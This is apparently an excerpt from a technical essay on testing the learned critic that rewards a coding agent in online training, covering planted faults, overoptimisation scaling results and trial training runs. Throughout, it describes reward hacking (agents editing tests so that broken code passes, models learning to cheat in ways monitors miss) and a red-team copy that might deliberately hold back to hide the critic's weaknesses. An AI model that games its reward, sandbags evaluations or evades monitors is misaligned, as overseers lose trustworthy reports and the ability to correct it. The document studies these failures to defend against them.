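The AI judge seems to have been reliable. Three security researchers labelled 100 of the cases and agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" labels. However, the search covered only single exchanges of text, without the tools or long tasks that a coding agent deals with. It could also find only the kinds of failure that its list of components could express.

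The fall to 4.3% is therefore evidence that the repair worked against this search. Similarly, Bukharin and colleagues' attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of attack and retraining. In both cases, there may have been few weaknesses left, or the search may have been unable to find those that remained.

### Planting faults to test the red team

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to tell these two explanations apart. They studied image classifiers whose developers had attacked their own systems, found few weaknesses, and claimed that tiny changes to an image could not fool the classifiers. The researchers modified each classifier so that at least one tiny change to every test image would fool it, while leaving most of the network unchanged. Then they ran the developers' original attack on the modified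 version. An attack that can't find a weakness known to exist is too weak to show that the original classifier has none.

The researchers required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the test images. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed to meet this requirement. One attack succeeded on only 4% because of an error in its code. With the error fixed and 75 search steps instead of 20, it succeeded on all of them. The classifier's developers had reported 60% accuracy under attack, but the corrected attack reduced it to 1%. The original attack on another classifier ignored its detector for suspicious images. An attack that took the detector into account cut the reported robustness from 99% to below 12%.

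To apply the idea to the coding agent, the company could retrain a spare copy of the critic to approve 20 kinds of bad action, changing as little else as possible. The red team then searches this copy without knowing what the company planted. Finding 19 of the 20 meets the same 95% standard, but if the team finds only 12, the company has reason to doubt the same kind of search when it turns up no flaws.

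The share of planted faults that the red team finds also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of natural fault it has missed in the real critic. If the red team finds 60% of the planted faults and 30 kinds of natural fault, it may have found 60% of the natural kinds too, which would mean there are about 50 and 20 remain. The estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the natural ones, which is likely when people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine.

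The difficulty of the planted faults must therefore be checked too. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a random search with about as many attempts as the real attack. For one classifier, the random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and they suspect the test was too easy to expose that classifier's poor evaluation. They advise starting with a test as hard as possible and easing it until the attack finds nearly all the planted faults. If the random search then does almost as well, the attack's success is weak evidence that it works. A good attack can also fail a test that is too hard, since the planted faults may be harder to find than any real ones.

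Another flawed evaluation passed the test because the attack worked, but the developers had called it with the wrong target. Planted faults can't reveal this kind of mistake, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Four of the improved attacks still failed the test even though they broke their target classifiers. If a red team scores low on planted faults, the faults it has verified are still real, but there is less reason to believe that no others exist.

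### Plotting finds against compute

The company can also track how quickly the red team finds new kinds of fault. The team might find 12 kinds in its first 10,000 attempts, 19 by 20,000, 25 by 40,000, 29 by 80,000 and 30 by 120,000. More of the same searching would then probably add little. If the count were still climbing steeply at 120,000, the company would have to keep searching before concluding anything.

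The company can use a standard statistical method called Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the red team's next find will be of a new kind. It first stops training the red team and draws a batch of finds from the finished model. The chance is roughly the share of finds in that batch whose kind appears only once. If six of 200 finds are the only examples of their kind, the chance is about 3%.

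Both methods describe only the search that found the faults. Reinforcement learning often settles on a few successful tricks, and the curve then flattens even if many other faults exist. If a second red team, starting from another model or using another trusted check, finds eight new kinds of fault, the first curve flattened too early. People should search too, since they may think of faults that none of the models looks for.

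### What if the red-team model holds back?

The argument so far assumes that the red team tries its best. But the search starts from a copy of the agent, and an agent with bad goals might prefer the critic to keep its weaknesses, so the copy could avoid actions that would reveal them. Buhl and colleagues worry about this kind of exploration hacking during training, but here it would happen during testing. The red team would find little, and the company would wrongly conclude that the critic was sound.

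Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, though they expect that new techniques for examining a model's internals will also be necessary. One check is to have a model the developer trusts attempt each task many times, and to keep the best attempt. This gives a lower limit on what a more capable model should achieve after training. For example, if a trusted model finds a fault on 2% of its attempts at a typical task, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. If the red-team copy finds faults on only 30% of such tasks after extensive training, the company shouldn't rely on the result, because the copy may be holding back or its training may have gone wrong.

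A developer could also train models to hold back and see whether its training methods overcome this. It could train a separate model to predict how much reward the red team would gain by exploring further. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap in their safety argument.

Planted faults help with a model that withholds effort on everything. They help less if the model can recognise them, because it can report the planted faults and omit the real ones. The company can make them harder to recognise by copying them from real mistakes that earlier critics made.

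Some of the researchers who proposed measuring oversight think that training can usually get a model to try, as long as success isn't too rare. But training can reinforce only what the model does at least occasionally. If the model knows a secret phrase that would signal other copies of itself to misbehave, but never writes it during the search, training can't reward the model for revealing it. So the company shouldn't rely only on copies of the agent. A model from another developer may be less well matched to the agent's abilities, but it has less reason to protect the agent.

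### Why keep an ordinary random sample as well?

The strengthened set shows where the critic fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary work. Suppose the critic misses 15 of 300 bad actions collected from ordinary work, or 5%. The red team then adds 100 bad actions, chosen because the critic misses them. The miss rate on the combined set is 115 out of 400, or 29%. If the red team had added 200, it would be 43%. The critic is the same in each case, so the combined rate depends mostly on how long the red team searched.

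*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on measuring AI behaviour, describes the same limitation. Searching for situations where a model fails does not show how likely those situations are in the real world. The talk suggests measuring behaviour directly on data from real users or, to compare several models, building realistic simulations of users. For the coding agent, this means keeping the ordinary held-out set separate from the cases found by red-teaming and reporting the held-out results separately.

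In principle, the company can convert finds into a frequency by weighting each one:

weight = probability under the real agent / probability under the red-team copy

If the copy commits a certain fault in five of 1,000 attempts, and each of those five actions is 50 times as likely under the copy as under the real agent, the real agent's estimated rate is 5 × (1/50) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method works for short outputs, but a whole task involves thousands of small choices whose ratios multiply together, so one or two attempts can dominate the estimate. The method also fails for any fault the copy never commits.

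Comparing two critics on a strengthened set can also mislead. The finds are the old critic's mistakes, so almost any other critic will do better on them. A new critic that misses just as many bad actions overall, but different ones, might catch 90 of the 100 finds and look much better. A fair comparison runs a fresh search against each critic, with the same budget and trusted check, and counts the distinct kinds of fault each search finds.

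A fault that is absent from the random sample may still be urgent, because the sample reflects only what the agent does now. Once the red team has found a new kind of fault, the company can search for it by running the trusted check over its logs, which grow by about 300,000 actions a month. If the fault appears twice in March and 40 times in April, and the agent's tasks have stayed much the same, training is probably already rewarding it.

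## Does a better validation score mean a better-trained model?

A critic with a better validation score usually trains a better policy, but the score is only a rough predictor of the policy's quality. It measures the critic's mistakes on the policy's current outputs, and training moves the policy towards outputs that the critic overrates.

Suppose the coding agent keeps getting a kind of repair task that it can't do. In 99 attempts out of 100 it hands back a program that still fails its test, and the critic correctly gives it a 0. In the other attempt it edits the test, and the critic gives it a 1. The critic is therefore right 99% of the time. If the company trains on these scores until it has fully optimised the training formula, with β at 0.1, the share of attempts that edit the test becomes

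0.01 × e¹⁰ / (0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 99.6%

The critic hasn't changed, but it is now right on only 0.4% of these attempts. The average reward has risen from 0.01 to almost 1, so training looks very successful in the logs. Engineers used to get programs that obviously failed, but now they get broken programs that appear to pass.

Much of this may not show in overall figures. If these tasks make up 5% of the agent's work and the critic judges everything else perfectly, its overall accuracy falls only from 99.95% to about 95%.

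### How a small error can allow a large loss

*Regret* is the true reward that a trained policy gives up compared with the best policy the developer could have had. A critic's average error limits regret only if training doesn't make any output much more common than it was in the test data. Let ε be the critic's average error on those data. Suppose that neither the truly best policy nor the policy with the highest critic score produces any output more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The critic can then overrate one of these policies by at most C × ε and underrate the other by at most C × ε, so

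regret ≤ 2 × C × ε

In the repair example, ε is 0.01 and C is about 100, so the limit is 2. Rewards in that example range from 0 to 1, so any result would fall within this limit. With the same C, an average error of 0.0001 would lower the limit to 0.02.

So for a fixed list of outputs that all appear in the test data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But no single error rate is low enough for every task, because the critic could be completely wrong about any output rarer than that rate. The guarantee also assumes that the company knows the average error exactly. A language model can produce so many different outputs that almost none of them appear in any test set, so C has no useful upper bound. The KL penalty doesn't provide one either, because it limits how far the policy moves on average and, as the repair example shows, can still let a rare output become common.

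### Can a reward be impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could safely optimise a stand-in for the true reward. They call the stand-in *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the stand-in but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the stand-in score can never lower the true reward.

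In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does, this reward is unhackable, because a plan that earns more reward is never worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one.

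Even the safer reward can rank a less valuable robot higher once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns only 0.9, although it is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the developer can vary a policy's probabilities continuously, a stand-in is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This still holds if the developer considers only policies close to the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable stand-in always exists as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward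 that depends only on the current situation and action.

Language models choose their words by probability, so a critic's scores are almost certainly hackable in this sense. This is a weak claim, because a reward counts as hackable if it puts just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never come near either. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is arguably too strict, and they point out that a hackable reward may never be hacked. They advise treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

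### The gold-reward experiments

A developer can't work out from theory how far training can go before it does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Measuring true quality with people would have required too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

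They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model went on rising. Gao and colleagues call the harmful part *overoptimisation*. They found that the gold score R followed simple curves:

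best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R is zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the β in the training formula. Best-of-n sampling has a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n.

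With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score is 1.0. This is the d for picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66, although the reward model rates the chosen answers higher. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

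Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak for one size from the others. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Reward models with the same validation loss (a measure of error on held-out comparisons) seemed to hold up about equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak. If it were true in general, a developer could predict how well a reward model would hold up almost entirely from its validation score.

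Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Cundy and Gleave's result, in which a heavier penalty kept models honest, fits this explanation, since a policy that stays close to a fairly honest model has less chance to learn to evade the detector. But Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on the training settings.

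The main weakness of the design is that the gold model resembles the models it grades. It therefore probably shares some of their errors, and it can't detect those errors. For this reason, Gao and colleagues treat the overoptimisation they measured as a lower limit.

### Random errors and patterned errors

A critic's errors don't have to make training harmful. Suppose its score is the true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with the output. If both follow a bell curve, picking outputs with a higher score still picks better outputs on average, and the share of each extra point that is real is

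variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real on average. This noise wastes optimization effort but never makes the policy worse. The gold scores in the experiment eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had some other form.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared random monitor errors with realistic ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests, much as the coding agent edited its tests. They could tell for certain which answers did this, so they built artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. They penalised the model whenever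 a monitor flagged an answer, and repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order each time.

The artificial monitors, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, suppressed cheating and improved honest performance at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The real monitors were a classifier that read the model's internal activations and a much larger language model that judged its answers. Under a simple penalty from either real monitor, most runs still ended with a model that cheated, because it learned to cheat in ways that the monitor tended to miss. The artificial monitors' errors were random, so the model had no such pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts earned more reward on average (about 1.25) than cheating (0.8), even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems at that stage.

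This comparison covers only one small model in one setting, answering without written reasoning, but it still weakens the idea that equal validation scores mean equal robustness. The company can check its own critic by writing ten slightly different versions of each bad action the critic missed. A critic that approves two of the ten is probably making scattered errors, while one that approves nine has a consistent blind spot that the model being trained could learn to exploit.

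### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and checked how well its scores predicted results. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results well. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt from several other test collections, selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and measured the quality of the selected answers. The correlation between benchmark score and quality was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same tendency in code and mathematics.

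In reinforcement learning, however, the benchmark could identify poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

Some reward models with top scores produced poor policies when the developer had built them from a different line of models than the policy, or had trained them on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. When the model lines differed, changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the performance gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and data, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

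Their figures may also overstate how well the reward models work. For each reward model, they report the best version of the policy from any point in training, across several training settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would therefore get the same result as one that stayed good, and a company that trains every night needs to know about the collapse.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the gold-reward design to ask the same question. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then let each one in turn play the gold standard for the other nine. They measured success by how much of the available improvement a policy achieved:

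(gold score of the trained policy − gold score at the start) / (gold score of a policy trained on the gold reward − gold score at the start)

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation between policies trained with reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could train policies of quite different quality. The ten reward models differed mainly in how many random label errors they had learned from, so real critics, which differ in the kind of mistakes they make, may be even harder to compare by accuracy alone.

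Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy was a better predictor when each test prompt had more answers. For reinforcement learning, it also helped to test whether the reward model could tell the best answers from middling ones, because training pushes the policy into the range where most answers look good. For best-of-n sampling, it was more useful to compare middling answers with poor ones. It made no consistent difference whether the test answers came from the model they later trained. This is some evidence against the earlier advice to split the critic's data by agent version, but the models compared were all ordinary ones that hadn't yet learned to exploit a reward.

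Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one critic gives a good action 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Both rank the pair correctly. With β at 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the good action by e^0.1, or about 1.1, under the first critic, and by e⁷, or about 1,100, under the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* trained a small language model with reward models that differed in accuracy and in how widely they spread their scores. Both accuracy and spread affected the results. Rescaling the scores for each prompt before using them would remove some of the difference.

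### Which of the critic's mistakes will training find?

If accuracy doesn't give enough information, a developer can look at individual mistakes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this by giving a judge a known flaw. Their judge was a language model that scored answers against a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should contain. They added a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged.

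They trained Qwen3-4B with four such flaws on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to pursue the bonus, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It never happened in the other two runs, and the researchers suspect that these needed more time because the model so rarely produced the feature.

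The bonus for self-praise did the worst damage. On a separate benchmark for following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus and 23.7 after training with it. On the health benchmark, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The clean judge also has flaws, and a bonus of 0.5 is large, so the experiment is better evidence of how hacking unfolds than of how often it would happen.

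On both datasets, the more strongly a rewarded feature was associated with good answers early in training, the sooner the model exploited the flaw. Self-praise, for example, was less common among good answers than among bad ones in the first 60 steps, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for it. Six runs are few, but the association could plausibly explain the timing, because training that rewards good answers also makes their incidental features more common.

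Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first exploited flaw before training began. They worked with real judges that compared a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the right answer. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that contains no mathematics at all, and the researchers studied 14 known tricks of this kind. For each trick they calculated

exposure = N × p × m

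where N is the number of answers in one training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick, and m is the judge's miss rate on it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the model uses 4% of the time and the judge passes half the time would earn a reward about five times per step.

In the 36 main runs, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's miss rate were correct in six of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits were correct in two. In six further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance and used pairs of tricks for which exposure and a single factor gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct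 in all six.

The study also contains a clear case in which a judge with a better score led to a worse result. Fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge made fewer mistakes overall, but it was far more likely to accept the particular tricks the model was using.

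All 12 cases of exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. When most honest attempts fail, a successful exploit scores well above that average, and its effect on the policy was about 2.6 times as strong as on easy problems. Wong and colleagues likewise found that adding easier problems reduced cheating.

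Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data to make them more common. Without this step, the model used one of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers and exploited nothing in 300 steps. Their results are therefore evidence about which loophole comes first, not about how likely any loophole is. Exposure also didn't predict what came later. In several runs, a second trick that the judge passed more often replaced the first. When the researchers blocked the leading trick in two exploited runs, another took over after only 10 or 20 steps.

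The company can calculate exposure for each fault in its strengthened set. Suppose the critic always passes one fault, which the agent commits in one action out of 10,000. With 2,000 scored actions a day, the critic rewards that fault about once every five days. Suppose the critic passes a second fault only 60% of the time, but the agent commits it in one action out of 500. The critic rewards that fault 2.4 times a day on average, so the company should fix it first. This comparison makes sense only for faults that the critic passes more often than the agent's other attempts at the same task. If the critic passes a fault less often than those attempts, training makes the fault less frequent, however common it was to begin with.

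### Trial training runs

Exposure covers only the faults that someone has already listed. To find out what training will do with the others, the company can train a trial policy. It copies the current agent into a sealed test environment, trains the copy only on the candidate critic's verdicts, and periodically scores it with a signal that is never used in the reward.

The experiments above got that signal in several ways. Gao and colleagues used a larger model. Lyu and colleagues used a program to check final answers, and it agreed with a person on 195 of 200. Wong and colleagues closed the loophole after training and measured how well the model did without it. For the coding agent, the company could use secret tests where they are conclusive, and elsewhere have engineers judge a random sample of actions without seeing the critic's verdicts.

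A trial might go like this:

| Scored actions used in training | Critic passes | Trusted check passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 62% | 61% | 1 point |
| **20,000** | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| **60,000** | 83% | 73% | 10 points |
| **120,000** | 91% | 64% | 27 points |

The critic's validation score on the original actions would be the same in every row, because the company hasn't changed the critic. Yet the copy improved up to about 60,000 actions and then got worse. If the trusted check covers 500 actions each time, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the rise from 71% to 73% could be chance, but the fall to 64% probably isn't.

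A second copy of the agent, trained on the trusted signal, would show how much improvement was possible. If it reached 81%, then 20 points of improvement were available, and training with the critic gained 12 of them at its peak and 3 by the end. Without this comparison, the company can't tell whether the critic is weak or the agent is unable to learn the tasks.

The trial has to resemble the real training. It should start from the agent that the company will train, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between policy and reward model can ruin the result. A smaller copy would need less compute, and Gao and colleagues saw similar overoptimisation in policies of two sizes, but two sizes are too few to rely on. The trial also needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually fails, because exploits spread most easily on those.

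Stopping a trial early can make a bad critic look safe. In the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the judge that rewarded self-praise would have passed a 400-step trial. The trial should therefore last at least as long as the training the company plans before its next test, and preferably longer.

One trial is rarely enough. If a flaw takes hold in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that it won't appear in a single run, but only about a 3% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. If ten full runs cost too much, the company can use validation scores, which are good enough to identify poor critics, to reject all but the most promising critic, and then spend its money on several runs with that one.

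The trusted signal must not share the critic's weaknesses. In the rubric experiment, the model trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which another language model compares answers. The model trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so choosing by Arena-Hard would have meant choosing the damaged model. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the same habits that the bonus had rewarded.

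## How can the online training loop itself be tested?

Trial runs show how training on a critic changes the agent when the tasks stay much the same. In deployment the agent's work changes, and the online loop is meant to help it adapt. For example, when the company takes on a customer whose projects use an unfamiliar programming language, the agent may behave badly for a while. The critic should then reject the bad actions, and the nightly training should make them rarer before they do much damage. The company can test this by planting a known fault in a copy of the agent and counting how many decisions the loop needs to remove it.

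### When is correction fast enough?

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) argues that this kind of correction is good enough when a situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody has to foresee every tricky case, because the system can learn from the cases that arise.

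To make this precise, let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, including its later consequences, if every later decision is a good one. Let k be the latency and T the number of decisions. Christiano's goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers intend, should be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

The square root comes from the theory of online learning. Because ρ includes later consequences, the total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions. A learner that keeps adjusting to its mistakes can make its average loss shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many decisions lead to only ten times the total loss. The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. The losses used to train neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar result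 for them, partly because a training method that fails to find the best settings also limits the well-behaved system in the comparison. He has no proof of this and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

The formula also assumes a perfect reward signal. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the mistakes that an imperfect one leaves behind:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T

Here ε is the share of decisions that stay wrong however long training continues, because the reward signal accepts them. Suppose k is 10 and ε is 1%, and ignore the unknown constants. After 10,000 decisions, the first term is 1,000ρ and the second is 100ρ. After a million decisions, both are 10,000ρ. After 100 million, the first is 100,000ρ and the second is 1,000,000ρ. At that point, halving the latency would lower the total by about 5%, while halving ε would lower it by about 45%. In general, the second term,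 which comes from the critic's errors, is larger than the first after more than (k/ε)² decisions, and faster retraining then helps less and less.

ε is not the critic's miss rate, since scattered misses do far less harm in training than misses concentrated in one kind of bad action. A held-out set therefore can't supply ε, and the company has to run the loop to see which mistakes remain.

The formula also doesn't give the invented company a useful forecast. The company's latency k is up to 10,000 decisions. After a year, or 3.65 million decisions, the first term alone is about 19 million ρ, but an agent that made the worst possible choice every time would lose only 3.65 million ρ. The first term doesn't fall below this worst case until k² decisions have passed, which takes 27 years with nightly retraining and 17 days with hourly retraining. For convex losses, a sharper argument replaces k√T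 with √(kT) by treating the decisions as k interleaved streams that each get feedback before their next decision. That would put the first term at about 190,000ρ after a year, or 5% of the worst case. Because these two reasonable versions of the bound differ by a factor of 100, the company needs to measure the loop directly.

### How does training remove a fault?

Brown, Kirch and colleagues divide the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five stages. Take the upload fault described earlier, in which the agent responds to a failed upload by posting the file to a public website. To remove it, all of the following must happen:

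1. The training data include failed uploads.
2. The agent sometimes does something else after a failed upload, such as reporting the error.
3. Reporting the error earns more reward than posting the file.
4. The training method turns this difference into a change in the agent.
5. The change carries over to failed uploads that the critic never reviewed.

The fault can persist if any stage fails. Ordinary flaws in the training set-up are enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

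A simple model shows how the first three stages interact. Suppose the agent has only two responses to a failed upload, a faulty one and a sound one. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, each update lowers the log-odds of the faulty response, on average, by an amount proportional to

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 − f − m)

where n is the number of failed uploads reviewed, p is the share that the agent handles badly, f is the critic's false-alarm rate on the sound response and m is its miss rate on the faulty one. The last factor is the difference in average reward between the two responses.

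The training signal against a fault is proportional to the difference between how often the critic flags the faulty action and how often it flags acceptable ones. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, that difference is 0.75. If the critic misses 90% of these particular uploads, the difference falls to 0.05 and the signal is a fifteenth as strong. Above a miss rate of 95%, training strengthens the fault. The signal is also weaker when the agent commits the fault consistently. It is about 25 times weaker for an agent that posts the file 99% of the time than for one that does so half the time, because the first agent rarely tries the alternative.

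### Planting a fault and timing its removal

The company can make the upload fault harmless in a sealed test environment with a fake website and worthless files. It fine-tunes a copy of the agent until the copy posts the file after half of failed uploads. Then it runs the ordinary loop on the copy, with the same critic, sampling and nightly update. A separate program monitors the fake website and counts the faults, so the count doesn't depend on the critic.

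The company should record:

- **How long the fault lasts.** It could count the fault as gone when the copy posts fewer than 1 in 100 files after failed uploads. Each night it tests this on a separate batch of tasks that never enters training. It also counts how many files the copy posted in its normal work before then, since these represent the actual losses.
- **Whether the fault returns.** The loop should run for several more weeks, and the tests should include unfamiliar repositories and differently worded requests.
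- **What else changes.** The copy might stop uploading files altogether, much as Cursor's model avoided risky edits. It might also switch to a website that the critic doesn't recognise. Brown and colleagues warn that penalising clumsy misbehaviour can make it subtler instead of rarer.

The test needs two more copies as controls. The first doesn't have the planted fault and goes through the same loop, to show which changes would have happened anyway. The second has the fault but goes through a loop that replaces the critic's verdict on every such upload with a pass. Planted habits sometimes fade under any further training, so if the fault disappears just as quickly in this copy, its removal can't be attributed to the critic.

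The company can then vary the share of actions reviewed, the latency and the critic's miss rate, one at a time. Some of the results are predictable. If the critic reviews a share s of actions and misses a share m of the faulty ones, the agent commits the fault 1/(s × (1 − m)) times on average before it gets its first penalty:

| Share reviewed | Miss rate on this fault | Faults up to the first penalty | Time, at 2 faults a day | Time, at 200 faults a day |
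|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 20% | 6.25 | 3.1 days | 45 minutes |
| **20%** | 10% | 5.6 | 2.8 days | 40 minutes |
| **100%** | 20% | 1.25 | 0.6 days | 9 minutes |
| **20%** | 90% | 50 | 25 days | 6 hours |

The penalty has no effect until the next update. For the fault that occurs twice a day, waiting for the nightly update adds half a day on average, so hourly retraining would shorten the delay only from about 3.6 days to 3.1. Reviewing every action would shorten it much more. For the fault that occurs 200 times a day, nearly all of the delay is the wait for the nightly update, and hourly retraining would cut the delay from a day to an hour or two.

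One penalty seldom removes a fault. If removal takes 20 penalties, the fault that occurs twice a day will last for at least two months at the company's present settings, and longer as it becomes rarer and harder to sample. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that every action is reviewed and only the retraining happens in batches.

The trial should also measure the company's actual latency. A coding session that starts just before the nightly update may continue for hours on the old version, and a backlog of reviews can delay the scores by a day. The company can compare the time of each action with the date of the newest reviews the agent had been trained on by then.

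### What have planted-fault experiments found?

The experiments behind the five-stage framework, also by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, included a small trial of this kind. The model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, had to classify another model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions as true or false. The researchers first fine-tuned it to accept false answers about health, which lowered the share of these lies it caught from 56% to 8%. They used only questions that the original model could answer correctly when asked directly, so it had the knowledge to catch the lies.

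They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated judge in place of the company's critic. When the model accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised it with a fixed probability (10%, 30%, 50% or 100%) and otherwise rewarded it. Catching the lie always earned the full reward, so honest work remained the best strategy under every judge. The weaker the judge, the further the model fell behind a control without the planted fault.

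Even with the perfect judge, the loop removed the fault slowly. After 6,380 training steps, the model caught 74% of the lies in a set of about 54 and was still improving, whereas the control had levelled off near 90% long before. After a shorter trial, the researchers might have concluded that the loop couldn't remove the fault at all.

Two real language models in the judge's role did slightly worse than simulated judges with the same catch rate. Real judges may always miss lies on the same questions, which would give the model a stable set of lies it could safely accept, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The explanation would fit the results of Wong and colleagues, whose random monitor errors did less harm than patterned ones. A company that varies the miss rate by flipping verdicts at random will therefore probably underestimate the harm done by a real judge's misses.

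In another experiment, the researchers trained a larger model to answer every question wrongly and then used debate training to restore its accuracy. During this training, they instructed it to keep answering health questions wrongly, which made up about 14% of the total. Its accuracy recovered quickly on other subjects and slowly on health, even though the judges readily noticed and penalised its attempts to fail.

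The mix of training questions turned out to be the cause. When half of them were about health, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health questions as on the others. When none were, the model's improvement on other subjects barely carried over to health, whereas without the instruction to fail it carried over almost completely. Brown and colleagues call this *generalisation splitting*, though they say they don't fully understand it and that another explanation may prove better.

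The model received its bad instruction throughout training, unlike an agent that has picked up a bad habit, and answering exam questions is much simpler than working in a repository. Still, the experiment is a reason for the company to vary the share of failed uploads in the reviewed sample as well. If the fault lasts much longer when failed uploads are scarce, good training on the rest of the agent's work isn't fixing it, and the company should review more failed uploads.

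### Training the critic and the policy together

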